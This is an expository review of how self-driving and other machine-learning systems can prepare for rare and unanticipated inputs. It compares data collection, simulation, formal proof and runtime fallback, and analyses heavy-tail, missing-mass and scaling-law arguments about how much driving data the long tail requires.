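# Data collection and its alternatives for handling rare and unanticipated inputs

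## What rare and unanticipated inputs are, and four ways to prepare for them

A machine-learning system that drives a car, guides a robot or advises a pilot will eventually meet a situation missing from its training data. A *rare input* occurs in the system's environment, but so seldom that the training data contain few or no examples of it. An *unanticipated input* is a situation that nobody listed when designing the system, and it may be common. Engineers have four main ways to prepare: collecting more recordings, simulating the events, proving properties of the system, and giving it a fallback for when something looks wrong. The fullest public record comes from self-driving cars.

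### How a system learns from examples

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, whereas in machine learning the programmer writes a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and a training procedure that gradually changes those values until the function's outputs match a set of examples. For a pedestrian detector, the examples might be street images in which people have marked every pedestrian. The method is attractive because nobody has to write down what a pedestrian looks like, but this also causes trouble when an image is unlike any of the examples. The function still produces an answer, and engineers have no rule they can read to find out whether that answer will be any good.

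*Generalisation* is correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data. Every useful system generalises to some extent, since no two camera frames are identical. The machine learning concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses a narrower definition, in which the unseen inputs must come from the same distribution as the training data (roughly, the same source with the same mix of conditions). An input from a different source is *out of distribution*, as data from a different time or environment often is.

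The narrower definition fits how engineers usually measure generalisation, which is by testing on recordings they held back from training. A good score is evidence that the system will handle similar driving well, but only weak evidence that it will handle anything else.

### Four kinds of difficult input

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman pictures training data as points on a plane, with one cluster from dry roads and another from wet ones. A road that is still damp after rain lies between the clusters, and a system without examples of it could arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A flood lies far outside both clusters, so the system has nothing to extrapolate from. In either case, the obvious remedy is to collect data on the missing condition.

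Spilled oil on dry pavement is a different problem. It is part of the dry-day driving the engineers set out to record, and it is missing from their data only because it happens so seldom. Koopman compares such events to million-dollar lottery prizes, which exist but would probably not appear in records of a million tickets. The heavy-tail argument is that these events matter because there are so many kinds of them that their risks add up.

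The last kind contains only familiar things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the post of an ordinary stop sign, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they intend to, and go. If a road worker is holding a loose pole with a stop sign on it, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The two scenes differ in whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Any decent data set has plenty of people, poles and stop signs, so if the second scene were missing, an inventory of objects would not reveal it. A thousand familiar things make about half a million pairs and 166 million triples, though only a small share of those combinations would call for different driving.

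### Rare to people and rare in the data

Koopman defines *edge cases* as "things under-represented (or entirely missing) in the training data", which covers all four. Something can be an edge case even if people see it often. Yellow raincoats are common, but Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

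The opposite mismatch also occurs. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point to an earlier classification that lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, even though the BMW and Daimler systems they mention drive themselves only in traffic jams (with a human ready to take over). They instead formalize the data-based definition. If P is the distribution of the training examples, a new observation x with correct label y is a corner case if and only if P(x, y) ≈ 0. They separate new objects in an otherwise ordinary scene from changes, such as fog, that alter the whole image while the objects stay familiar. Under this definition, fog stops being a corner case once engineers add foggy images to the training data.

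That settles what to call fog, but not whether the system now copes with it. On the second question, Koopman's version seems to go too far. Koopman holds that any mistake by a self-driving car without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. If so, no failure could count against the claim that edge cases cause the failures. Koopman also reports that retraining sometimes fails to fix a problem, citing Waymo's robotaxis and school buses. Tech Brew, a technology news site, describes the school-bus trouble as too common to count as an edge case. "Under-trained" is a poor description of a system that keeps failing after extra training on the very thing it gets wrong. It is cleaner to use "edge case" to describe the data and to measure how the system behaves on edge cases.

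### Limiting the conditions

Designers can limit the inputs a system must handle by restricting where and when it operates. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) uses the term *operational design domain* for the circumstances in which an automated driving system is meant to work. The domain can set limits on place, time and weather, as well as on the state of the vehicle, such as its speed or sensor range. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, below a certain speed, when there is no snow.

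EASA treats the domain as a list of parameters, each with a permitted range, which gives a precise way to describe unforeseen inputs. An *outlier* falls outside the range of at least one listed parameter. A *novelty* falls inside every listed range but should have been excluded, because the designers left out a parameter that mattered. For example, a flooded underpass on a clear morning would be a novelty in a domain that limits rainfall and visibility but has no parameter for standing water.

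The limits must also be enforced, which is a human job with conventional machines. Pilots, for example, are supposed to stay out of extreme weather. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that a driverless car has nobody on board to do this. The car itself must refuse trips outside its domain, and it needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event forces it out at short notice.

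### The grid in ISO 21448

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as failed hardware and software bugs, while ISO 21448 covers harm from a car in which everything works as built. ISO's examples of such harm include an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead, and a system that cannot process an uncommon sign because the specification left it out.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, set out the goals, which come to roughly this:

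| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Evaluate each scenario and modify the system until the risk is acceptable | Enlarge this area |
| **Unknown** | Search for such scenarios, and show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low | Harmless, though nobody has confirmed it |

"Hazardous" is relative to a given system. A scenario leaves the hazardous column when engineers improve the car, and it leaves the unknown row when somebody discovers it. The size of each area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how likely each one is and how bad the result would be. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) identifies the explicit treatment of the unknown and unsafe scenarios as the original part.

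It is also the hardest part to carry out. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reviews 159 articles on generating test scenarios with the standard in mind. It notes that ISO 21448 lists 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but has no measure of how completely a set of scenarios covers the real world, and that covering all of it is infeasible. Koopman and Widen similarly object that the whole approach presumes developers can arrive at complete enough specifications before they deploy. A company can follow the process faithfully and still have little idea how large its unknown and hazardous area is.

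The grid's "unknown" also differs from "missing from the data", though writers sometimes treat the two as the same. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives out-of-distribution inputs as its example of the unknown and unsafe, and inputs outside the operational design domain as its example of the known and unsafe. This works as a rough guide, but the training data may contain no floods even though every engineer knows about them. A company's archive may also hold a recording of some strange event that no engineer has ever looked at.

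### Drive, fail, retrain

In the early years of self-driving cars, companies usually dealt with edge cases by collecting more data. They put cars on the road, recorded what happened, looked for moments when the software did badly, added examples of those moments to the training data and trained again. Tesla proposed finding such moments without waiting for a failure, by comparing the human driver's behaviour with the automated system's and looking at the disagreements (Liu and Feng, 2022, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*).

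The practice rested on a belief that enough data would eventually capture every case. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, compared it to Pokémon in an interview with Tech Brew. The idea is that once a company has collected every case, the system will already have seen whatever happens next. Olson thinks this fails because new situations never stop arising. Koopman writes that companies reached the same conclusion after spending a few tens of billions of dollars, and Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* states that "more data is necessary, but not sufficient". These are opinions from people close to the work, not measurements. The conclusion also suited Mobileye, which was announcing tools for targeted training at the time.

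When a few common faults cause most of the failures, fixing each one as it appears makes the car visibly better, and Koopman concedes that this may have been enough in the early stages. It helps much less once the remaining failures come from a great many separate causes, each very rare, as Koopman (2018) had warned in workshop slides.

Liu and Feng add a reason why more data helps less than one might expect. Training averages the parameter adjustments computed from many examples. Examples of ordinary driving contain almost no information about avoiding crashes, but they add noise to the average. If one example in a million carries the useful information, the variance of the estimate is at least a million times what it would be with the ordinary examples' contribution removed. This result assumes that rare and ordinary examples produce adjustments of similar size, which Liu and Feng think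 plausible early in training. Training only on the rare moments would fix the problem, provided someone can identify them. These moments must include near misses that the system handled well, as well as crashes, because the system has to learn from both.

A weaker form of the belief survives these objections. The data may not need to contain every event if they are varied enough for the system to generalise to the rest. Humans are the standard example. Olson notes that a sixteen-year-old fresh from driving lessons can reason through a situation never seen before, and expects systems with a model of how people and the world behave to need far less data. Liu and Feng list a similar approach as a possible remedy, but call applying it to safety-critical systems an open problem.

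### What each response needs in advance

The flooded underpass is a useful test for all four responses. **Data collection** requires recorded examples, so cars with the right sensors must already have been near floods, and someone must have found those recordings among the rest. Laura Major, the chief executive of Motional, said in early 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data from its fleet was helpful. The advantage of data collection is that it can capture events nobody thought of beforehand.

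**Simulation** can produce events that have never happened, as long as a person or a model can generate them. Typically an engineer writes a scenario with ranges of values, and software picks from them. In an example from Birkemeyer and colleagues, a car drives through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. A search over those ranges may find a dangerous pair of speeds that nobody had thought of, but it will never produce standing water unless somebody put water in the simulator. Most of the methods in their review derive scenarios from databases of real observations, so simulation can have the same gaps as the recordings. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, notes that recordings look real but give little control over rare hazards, while simulation gives that control but is less realistic.

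**Proof** needs a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. A proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, even inputs no one has recorded. A minimum distance to the car in front is easy to specify. A rule against entering deep water is also easy to write once someone has thought of it, but applying it requires a reliable estimate of depth from the sensors. Liu and Feng worry that the assumptions behind such guarantees can change from one scenario to the next, and that they are hard to design and check in traffic, where so many things vary at once.

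**Fallback** requires a sign that something is wrong and a safe response, but nobody has to have described the event beforehand. Koopman recalls seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowing down because something about the scene felt off. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that was invisible from the car. Koopman could brake without first working out that there was a leash. The engineered counterpart is a *runtime monitor*, a separate component that checks inputs or proposed actions and can make the car slow down, stop or ask a distant human for advice (remote assistance). ISO calls the stopped state at the end of an unfinished trip a *minimal risk condition*.

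Both requirements are hard to meet. According to Koopman, learned systems tend to be overconfident on the inputs they handle worst, so the sign may never appear. Stopping is also not always safe. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped because they could not proceed safely and then got in the way of emergency crews.

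## Mathematical arguments about how many examples the tail requires

### The heavy-tail ceiling

Suppose a self-driving car meets a problem it cannot handle once every 100,000 miles, and its developer fixes each kind of problem the first time it appears in testing. Whether 100 million miles of testing will make the car safe depends mostly on how many kinds of problems there are.

Suppose a car meets a surprise every 100,000 miles on average, all kinds of surprise are equally common, and the developer tests the car for 100 million miles and fixes every kind it meets. If there are 100 kinds, each occurs once per 10 million miles. Testing turns up each kind about ten times, and the chance of missing any particular one is e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000, so almost no surprises remain after the fixes. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs once per 10 billion miles. The car still meets about 1,000 surprises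 in testing, but almost every one is the only example of its kind. The developer fixes about 995 kinds, which leaves 99% of them, and the car then meets a surprise every 101,000 miles instead of every 100,000.

Koopman (2018) gave this example in *Software Risk and Autonomy* with every mileage ten times larger. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman concludes that a heavy tail could prevent repeated driving, failing and fixing from ever producing an acceptably safe car, and that the car therefore also needs a way to detect surprises. This conclusion is tentative, and the slide that describes the real world as heavy-tailed has a question mark in its title.

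Testing against the long list does make progress, so "ceiling" slightly overstates the problem. Removing half the surprises takes about 7 billion miles, and removing 90% takes 23 billion. Seeing every kind of surprise would take about 121 billion miles on average, compared with 52 million for the short list. But Koopman now writes that the safety question is whether developers can catch enough surprises to live with the risk from the rest, not whether they can catch them all.

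The example optimistically assumes that every fix works. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that surprises can also occur together, because a flood or a Halloween parade affects many cars at once. A whole fleet may then encounter the same defect before anybody can repair it.

In another respect the example is too harsh, because it assumes that fixing one kind of surprise doesn't help the car with any other. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 families, and fixing one member fixes its whole family. Each family turns up once per 100 million miles, so the same testing leaves 37% of the surprises instead of 99%. A "kind" is whatever range of situations one fix covers, so the length of the list depends on the system as well as the road, and is shorter for a system that generalises better.

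### Estimating what is still missing

A developer can use the test log to estimate how much of the list testing has missed, even without knowing the list's length. The *missing mass* is the total probability of the kinds of surprise that have not yet appeared. If kind k has probability pₖ and testing has produced n surprises, the expected missing mass is Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ. Each term is the probability of one kind times the chance that none of the n surprises was of that kind.

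The usual estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose test drivers have logged 200 surprises, which engineers sort into 50 kinds, and 12 of those kinds have appeared only once. The estimate is then 12/200, or 6%, which is about one surprise in 17. If drivers meet one surprise per 100,000 miles, they will meet a new kind about every 1.7 million miles.

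The number of kinds seen exactly once gives an estimate of the missing mass, without any guess about how many kinds exist. A kind with probability pₖ turns up exactly once in n surprises with probability npₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all kinds and dividing by n gives the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 surprises.

With Koopman's short list, almost no kinds would have been seen exactly once after 100 million miles, so the estimate would be close to zero. With the long list, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of kinds seen exactly once, for an estimate of 99%. The difference is already clear after 10 million miles and 100 surprises, when the short list gives about 37 kinds seen once and the long list nearly 100. A developer could therefore learn from 10 million miles of driving that completing the collection would take billions. An estimate that keeps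 falling as the miles add up, rather than staying near 100%, is a sign that collection is working.

The estimate depends on how engineers group surprises into kinds. If they file every surprise as unique, the estimate stays at 100%, and if they file everything under "obstacle in road", it drops to zero almost at once. The sensible rule is to group surprises that one fix would cover, but they then have to test the fix on variations of the event. Somebody also has to notice each surprise, and the log has to come from the conditions the car will drive in, so a new city or season partly resets the count. Missing mass measures how often new kinds will occur, not how much harm they will do, and the last 1% of surprises could easily include the worst ones.

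### How fast a long tail shrinks

Koopman's lists make every kind equally likely, which keeps the arithmetic simple. In a more realistic tail, some kinds are fairly common, and there are more and more kinds at each level of increasing rarity. The usual model is Zipf's law, in which the kth most common kind has a probability proportional to 1/kᵇ. A smaller b gives a heavier tail, and b must exceed 1 if there are infinitely many kinds.

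Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) gives the learning curve for a system that only memorises, which gets a kind of input right only if it has seen that kind before. Its error equals the missing mass. After T examples it has probably seen the kinds with a probability above 1/T and missed most of the others. Under Zipf's law with exponent b, the cut-off falls at about rank T to the power 1/b, and adding up the probabilities beyond that rank gives an error proportional to T to the power −(b−1)/b. For b = 2 the error falls as T to the power −1/2, so halving it takes four times the data. For b = 1.25 it falls as T to the power −0.2, so halving it takes 32 times the data.

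These curves have no upper limit, but they also depend on the tail keeping its shape beyond the observed part. Hutter fitted Zipf's law to the first 20,469 words of a book and found that the rarest words departed from it, so the error did not follow a power law either. Nobody knows whether the rarest road events would also depart from a fitted law, or in which direction.

### Noise on top of scarcity

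A system that memorises needs to see a rare event only once. Neural networks learn by many small adjustments, and Liu and Feng argue that for them rarity causes a problem beyond the wait for an example. This problem, which they call the "curse of rarity", is the millionfold rise in variance described earlier.

A toy model with a single parameter shows why rare events require so many examples. Each ordinary example pushes the parameter up or down by 1 with equal chance, and each rare example, which has probability p = 10⁻⁶, pushes it up by 1. After n examples, the rare events have raised the parameter by about np. The ordinary pushes cancel on average, but they form a random walk that typically shifts the parameter by about √n. The rare events' contribution matches this noise only when n reaches 1/p², or a trillion examples, by which time the rare event has occurred about a million times.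 Without the ordinary pushes, one occurrence would be enough to move the parameter the right way, and that takes about 1/p, or a million, examples. The noise therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by another 1/p.

Liu and Feng's proof is the same calculation for a general network. Let Y be the adjustment from one example and μ its average, so the variance is E[Y²] − μ². Replacing the ordinary adjustments with zeros leaves μ unchanged, because they already averaged zero. If the size of an adjustment is independent of whether the event is rare, only a fraction p of E[Y²] remains. The new variance is pE[Y²] − μ², which is at most p times the old variance.

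The two assumptions are hard to satisfy at the same time. Liu and Feng say that ordinary examples give adjustments as large as rare ones mainly at the start of training. At that stage, the network still has much to learn from ordinary examples, so their adjustments do not average zero. Later the adjustments do average roughly zero, but if the network has learned ordinary driving well, each one should also be small, and the noise should fade. Liu and Feng reply that neither condition has to hold exactly. The argument still needs a reason why ordinary driving would keep producing large adjustments after the network has nothing left to learn from it.

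Liu and Feng also hold that the shape of the tail is not essential, and that the real difficulty is rarity in a complex environment. Koopman's example seems to contradict them, since surprises are equally rare on both lists but the outcomes are very different. I think they are answering separate questions. Liu and Feng treat all safety-critical events as one set and ask how clearly a system can learn from it, so only the set's total probability matters, whereas Koopman asks how many separate things there are to learn.

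### The signal-to-noise argument

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, give a reason why the noise persists. They argue that driving often allows several correct actions, but a recording contains only one. For example, a driver behind a slow truck may overtake or wait. Even after a network has learned the correct odds, training keeps pushing it towards whichever action the driver took.

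They build this into a small artificial problem for a network with one hidden layer. Nine in ten examples are of a single common type, whose label is chosen with equal probability from two correct answers. The remaining tenth consists of many rare inputs whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. Each rare input has one fixed label, and recognising it depends on the network's weights along one direction.

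1. A rare input with probability p appears about pT times in T training steps. Its label never changes, so its pushes add up, and the signal is proportional to pT.
2. Common inputs push at random. In a space of d dimensions, a random push has a component of only about 1/√d along any one direction. Over T steps these components accumulate like a random walk, to about √(T/d).
3. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about p√(Td). For the network to learn the input reliably, this must reach at least some constant, so T must be at least about 1/(dp²).
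4. Under Zipf's law, if ε is the total probability of all inputs from some rank onwards, the input at that rank has a probability of about ε to the power b/(b−1). Substituting this for p gives a T of at least about 1/d times ε to the power −2b/(b−1).

Equivalently, the error falls no faster than T to the power −(b−1)/(2b). This exponent is half that of a system that memorises after a single exposure, and the difference is due to the noise.

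| Tail | Learner | Exponent | Data to halve the error | Data to cut it 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2 | Memorises at first sight | 0.5 | 4 times | 10⁴ times |
| b = 2 | Network with noisy common labels | 0.25 | 16 times | 10⁸ times |
| b = 1.25 | Memorises at first sight | 0.2 | 32 times | 10¹⁰ times |
| b = 1.25 | Network with noisy common labels | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10²⁰ times |

The factor d weakens the result more than the essay suggests. If d is 10,000, an input with probability 10⁻⁴ needs about 10,000 steps, which is how long it takes to appear once, so the noise adds no steps. An input with probability 10⁻⁸ needs 10¹² steps, during which it appears 10,000 times. The noise adds steps only for inputs rarer than about 1 in d, though that presumably includes most serious driving hazards.

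### How far the construction resembles driving

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua designed this problem to rule out generalisation between rare inputs. They allow the inputs' labels to be arbitrary and suggest choosing them at random, so a system that had learned 999 rare inputs perfectly could still only guess the label of the next. On a road, however, a system that has learned to stop for a fallen cyclist has presumably learned something about a fallen motorcyclist.

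The evidence on how much such structure helps is mixed, and it comes from outside driving. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, trained networks on artificial data generated by a grammar. A label expands into parts, the parts expand into smaller parts, and some of the expansion rules are rare, with frequencies that follow a Zipf-like distribution. When the network had to name the label of a whole input, the error eventually fell at the memorising rate, (b−1)/b. Compositional structure did not improve that rate, because one unfamiliar part was usually enough to make the answer wrong. When the network had to predict the next symbol in a sequence, the structure of the grammar set the long-run exponent and the Zipf tail affected only the details. It is not obvious which task driving resembles.

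The labelling result also fits Mobileye's account in one respect. The inputs determined those labels unambiguously, and the networks learned at the memorising rate rather than at half that rate.

The extra factor in the bound comes from the training method, which engineers can change, rather than from the "fundamental information-theoretic limits" that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write of. Their rare labels are fixed, so a single example contains everything there is to learn about an input. A program that stored unusual inputs and their labels in a table would learn each one the first time it appeared.

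Even for that method, the argument for the noise term is more of a sketch than a proof. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's solution for their own network, a common input switches off each hidden unit that handles rare inputs, so that input does not adjust the unit. Common examples can therefore disturb the rare directions only while those units still respond to them, perhaps early in training. The appendix lets the noise accumulate over all T steps but does not show that the units stay on that long. This looks to me like the weakest step in the argument.

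The analysis also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, which applies the same step size to every parameter. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, compared it with Adam, a widely used method that rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent adjustments. They trained a small language model and grouped the words by frequency. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rare words, while Adam improved on every group. They then added about 10,000 classes with five images each to a standard set of handwritten digits, so that half the images belonged to rare classes. Only plain gradient descent stalled on that half.

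The gap remained when every step used the whole data set, so random noise did not cause it. In plain gradient descent, each class's contribution to the update is proportional to its frequency, so a step size small enough for the common classes is far too small for the rare ones. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analyses the same effect in simple models of word pairs. In these models, gradient descent scales worst with vocabulary size when the frequency of the kth most common word is proportional to 1/k.

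None of this refutes Mobileye's argument, because Kunstner and colleagues measured how well the models fitted their training data, and rescaling a parameter's steps enlarges its noise along with its signal. Their results show that rare classes can stall plain gradient descent for a reason unrelated to ambiguous labels, and that a standard tool largely removes this problem.

Developers also need not train on driving events in their natural proportions. Kunstner and colleagues found that giving rare classes more weight can improve plain gradient descent. Under Mobileye's formula, if a developer discards 99% of recordings as dull and keeps every rare event, p rises a hundredfold, so the number of training examples needed falls by a factor of 10,000 and the amount of raw driving needed falls by a factor of 100. Selection can remove the need for extra data to overcome noise, but developers must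 still collect enough driving for the rare event to occur in front of a sensor. Liu and Feng add that existing rebalancing methods usually handle imbalances below a thousand to one, while those in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to one.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, accept most of this. They list mining fleets for rare events and photorealistic simulation among the ways to improve the signal-to-noise ratio. They argue against adding more of the same data, and then present their company's alternative, an in-house tool that finds and names the scenarios a model gets wrong. This commercial interest is a reason to check their numbers, though it does not make the mathematics wrong.

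### The figure of 10⁴⁰

A model's *loss* is the average penalty for its predictions, which training tries to reduce. According to the two essays, cutting the loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ would take roughly 10⁴⁰ times more parameters and data. If the loss is proportional to the amount of data to the power −a, then reducing it by a factor F takes F to the power 1/a times more data. With F = 10⁴ and a = 0.1, this gives 10⁴⁰, which matches the essays' figure.

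The exponent is the trouble. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua attribute values below 0.1 to "Chinchilla and its many cousins". The Chinchilla paper is Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which takes its nickname from the model it introduced. From more than 400 training runs, they fitted the loss L for a model with N parameters and D tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text as

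L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The original fit gave a data exponent of 0.28, nearly three times the figure in the essays. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart, refitted the equation, and found a data exponent of 0.366 (standard error 0.02) and a parameter exponent of 0.348. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early.

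Exponents below 0.1 come from an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), which reported 0.095 for data, 0.076 for parameters and 0.050 for computing power. The studies differ mainly in the equation they fitted. The Chinchilla equation includes a floor of 1.69, the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is not fully predictable, while Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to the whole loss with no floor. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes the different exponents to the different form of the equation.

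When the loss has a floor, the total falls by a smaller percentage than the removable part does. In the refitted equation, with a very large model and 4 billion tokens, the removable part is about 0.64 and the floor is 1.82. Cutting the removable part by 1% therefore cuts the total by only about a quarter of a percent, and the total falls near that point with an exponent of about 0.095. This equals Kaplan's figure partly by luck, since the training texts differed, but it shows how one curve can yield both exponents.

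| Source of the data exponent | Exponent | Data to halve the loss | Data to cut it 10-fold | Data to cut it 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10¹⁰ times | 10⁴⁰ times |
| Kaplan and colleagues (whole loss) | 0.095 | 1,500 times | 3 × 10¹⁰ times | 10⁴² times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (loss above the floor) | 0.28 | 12 times | 3,700 times | 2 × 10¹⁴ times |
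| Besiroglu and colleagues (loss above the floor) | 0.366 | 7 times | 540 times | 9 × 10¹⁰ times |

If the figure of 10⁴⁰ is based on the Chinchilla equation, it is too large by 26 to 29 orders of magnitude. Correcting it makes little practical difference to the goal in the essay, because a developer with a million hours of driving who needed 9 × 10¹⁰ times more would still have to record about ten trillion years of driving. The correction matters much more for modest goals. A tenfold improvement would require between 540 and 3,700 times the data, which a company with a growing fleet might at least consider, instead of ten billion times, which is out of the question.

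All the large entries in the table are also extrapolations far beyond the evidence. Kaplan and colleagues varied the amount of data over somewhat more than two orders of magnitude, and Hoffmann and colleagues over about two. Kaplan and colleagues themselves say that performance must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

In Mobileye's argument, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also note that b = 1.25 gives an exponent of 0.1, "the empirical ballpark", and treat the match as support for their explanation. But they did not measure b in language or in driving. They describe b = 2 as a moderate tail like that of natural language, whereas the usual form of Zipf's law for words has b close to 1, and at b = 1 their formula gives an exponent of zero. The language models also did not learn by plain gradient descent. Kaplan and colleagues used Adam for most of their models, and Hoffmann and colleagues trained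 Chinchilla with a variant of it.

Slow improvement can have causes other than a heavy tail, so a power-law learning curve does not prove that the data has one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power-law learning curves for small networks that predicted the next step of a random walk on a random graph, even though neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law.

### From language-model loss to driving failures

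Even a correct exponent for language would be weak evidence about crashes. A language model's loss measures how little probability it gave to the token that came next. At the Chinchilla floor of 1.69, even a perfect model would give that token a typical probability of only about 18%, because many continuations are reasonable, so a low probability does not mean the model failed. A driving model that imitates people has a floor for the same reason, since drivers choose differently in the same situation, and most of those differences are harmless.

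Loss and mistakes need not fall at the same rate either. Chinchilla used about the same computing power as the earlier model Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The refitted equation predicts that its loss should be about 1.3% lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, Chinchilla got 32.4% of answers wrong and Gopher got 40% wrong, a drop of about a fifth. If only the loss above the floor counts, the predicted drop is 14%, which is closer. The comparison is rough because the models differed in other ways too, but it shows that the size of the improvement depends heavily on how it is measured.

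For rare hazards, average loss can instead understate the danger. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a fallen motorcycle rider lying in the road. If such scenes have probability p and the car gets every one wrong, they add only an amount of order p to the average loss, so the loss could be very low even though the car never stopped for people lying in the road. This is a good argument against judging safety by average loss, but it applies equally to a calculation that starts from a loss of 10⁻² and treats 10⁻⁶ as the standard for safe driving.

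A finding from language models is more encouraging for data collection. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training set. The loss on this text was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell nearly in step with the loss on familiar text. Adding ordinary data therefore helped with unfamiliar data, which would be impossible if labels were unrelated, as in Mobileye's argument. However, Wikipedia consists mostly of ordinary sentences, so the average loss on it contains little information about the strangest ones.

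The exponent may depend on the kind of data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the data exponent, with no adjustable parameters, from two properties of a text collection: how quickly the next word becomes more predictable as the reader sees more of the preceding text, and how quickly the statistical link between two words weakens with the distance between them. If that is right, driving has its own exponent, which researchers can find only by measuring driving models, as some have begun to do.

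## Controlled experiments on adding data

Researchers at several companies have measured how driving networks improve with more data. They used imitation learning, in which a network receives a recorded traffic scene and learns to reproduce what the human driver did next. An *open-loop* test compares the network's planned path with the recorded one. In a *closed-loop* test, the network drives in a simulator, so its actions affect its later inputs and small errors can build up.

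### More driving of the same kind

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours, or 5.6 million miles, of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. They trained 84 networks of various sizes at seven levels of computing power. The networks received lists of nearby road users, lanes and traffic lights instead of camera images. The loss of the best network at each level fell along a power law with a floor, as in the Chinchilla equation. The number of failures in closed-loop driving fell along a similar curve. A 30-second scenario counted as a failure if the car crashed, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

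The study's closed-loop curve doesn't isolate the effect of adding data, because the networks grew at the same time. The study estimates that the best way to use a hundredfold increase in computing power is to train a network with about 18 times as many parameters on about 8 times as many examples.

Baniodeh and colleagues also don't measure rare scenarios separately. They report separate losses for Waymo's own car, other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. For closed-loop testing, they chose interesting and varied scenarios, which are presumably harder than ordinary driving, but they report only the total number of failures. If surprises came once per 100,000 miles, as in Koopman's example, the data set would contain about 56 of them. A network could get much better or worse at those 56 without visibly changing the average.

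One side experiment is more encouraging for rare events. Networks trained only on the movements of other road users still learned to predict the path of Waymo's car. Ten miles of observing others was as useful for training as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. Recordings of another driver dealing with a flood may therefore provide part of the benefit of a demonstration. However, Waymo's own vehicles made all these recordings, so the other traffic was in the same places under the same conditions.

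Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, came closer to varying only the data. At NVIDIA, they trained a camera-based network on sets that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 hours, each containing the one before, and tested it in regions absent from training. The network had to predict the car's path for the next three seconds. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error at the end of that path from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres, or by 2.6%. Naumann and colleagues then extended the fitted curve to estimate the cost of further gains:

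| Further reduction in error | Extra driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 hours |
| 3% | 29,000 hours |
| 5% | 273,000 hours |

The hours of driving needed climb this steeply because the curve has a floor. The fitted values put it less than 7% below the error at 8,192 hours, so on this curve no amount of driving would reduce the error by 10%. But the floor depends partly on the network. With an image-processing part about twice as large, the network matched the old result with only about 3,000 hours. A company that had kept the smaller network might have concluded that more data had stopped helping. The extrapolations also tend to underestimate how much data is needed. A curve fitted to the sets up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

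NVIDIA reported its results by manoeuvre. About 92% of the data was lane keeping, 5% turns and 3% lane changes. Even with all the data, the error was about twice as large for turns as for lane keeping. All three manoeuvres are ordinary, and the study has no separate result for rare events.

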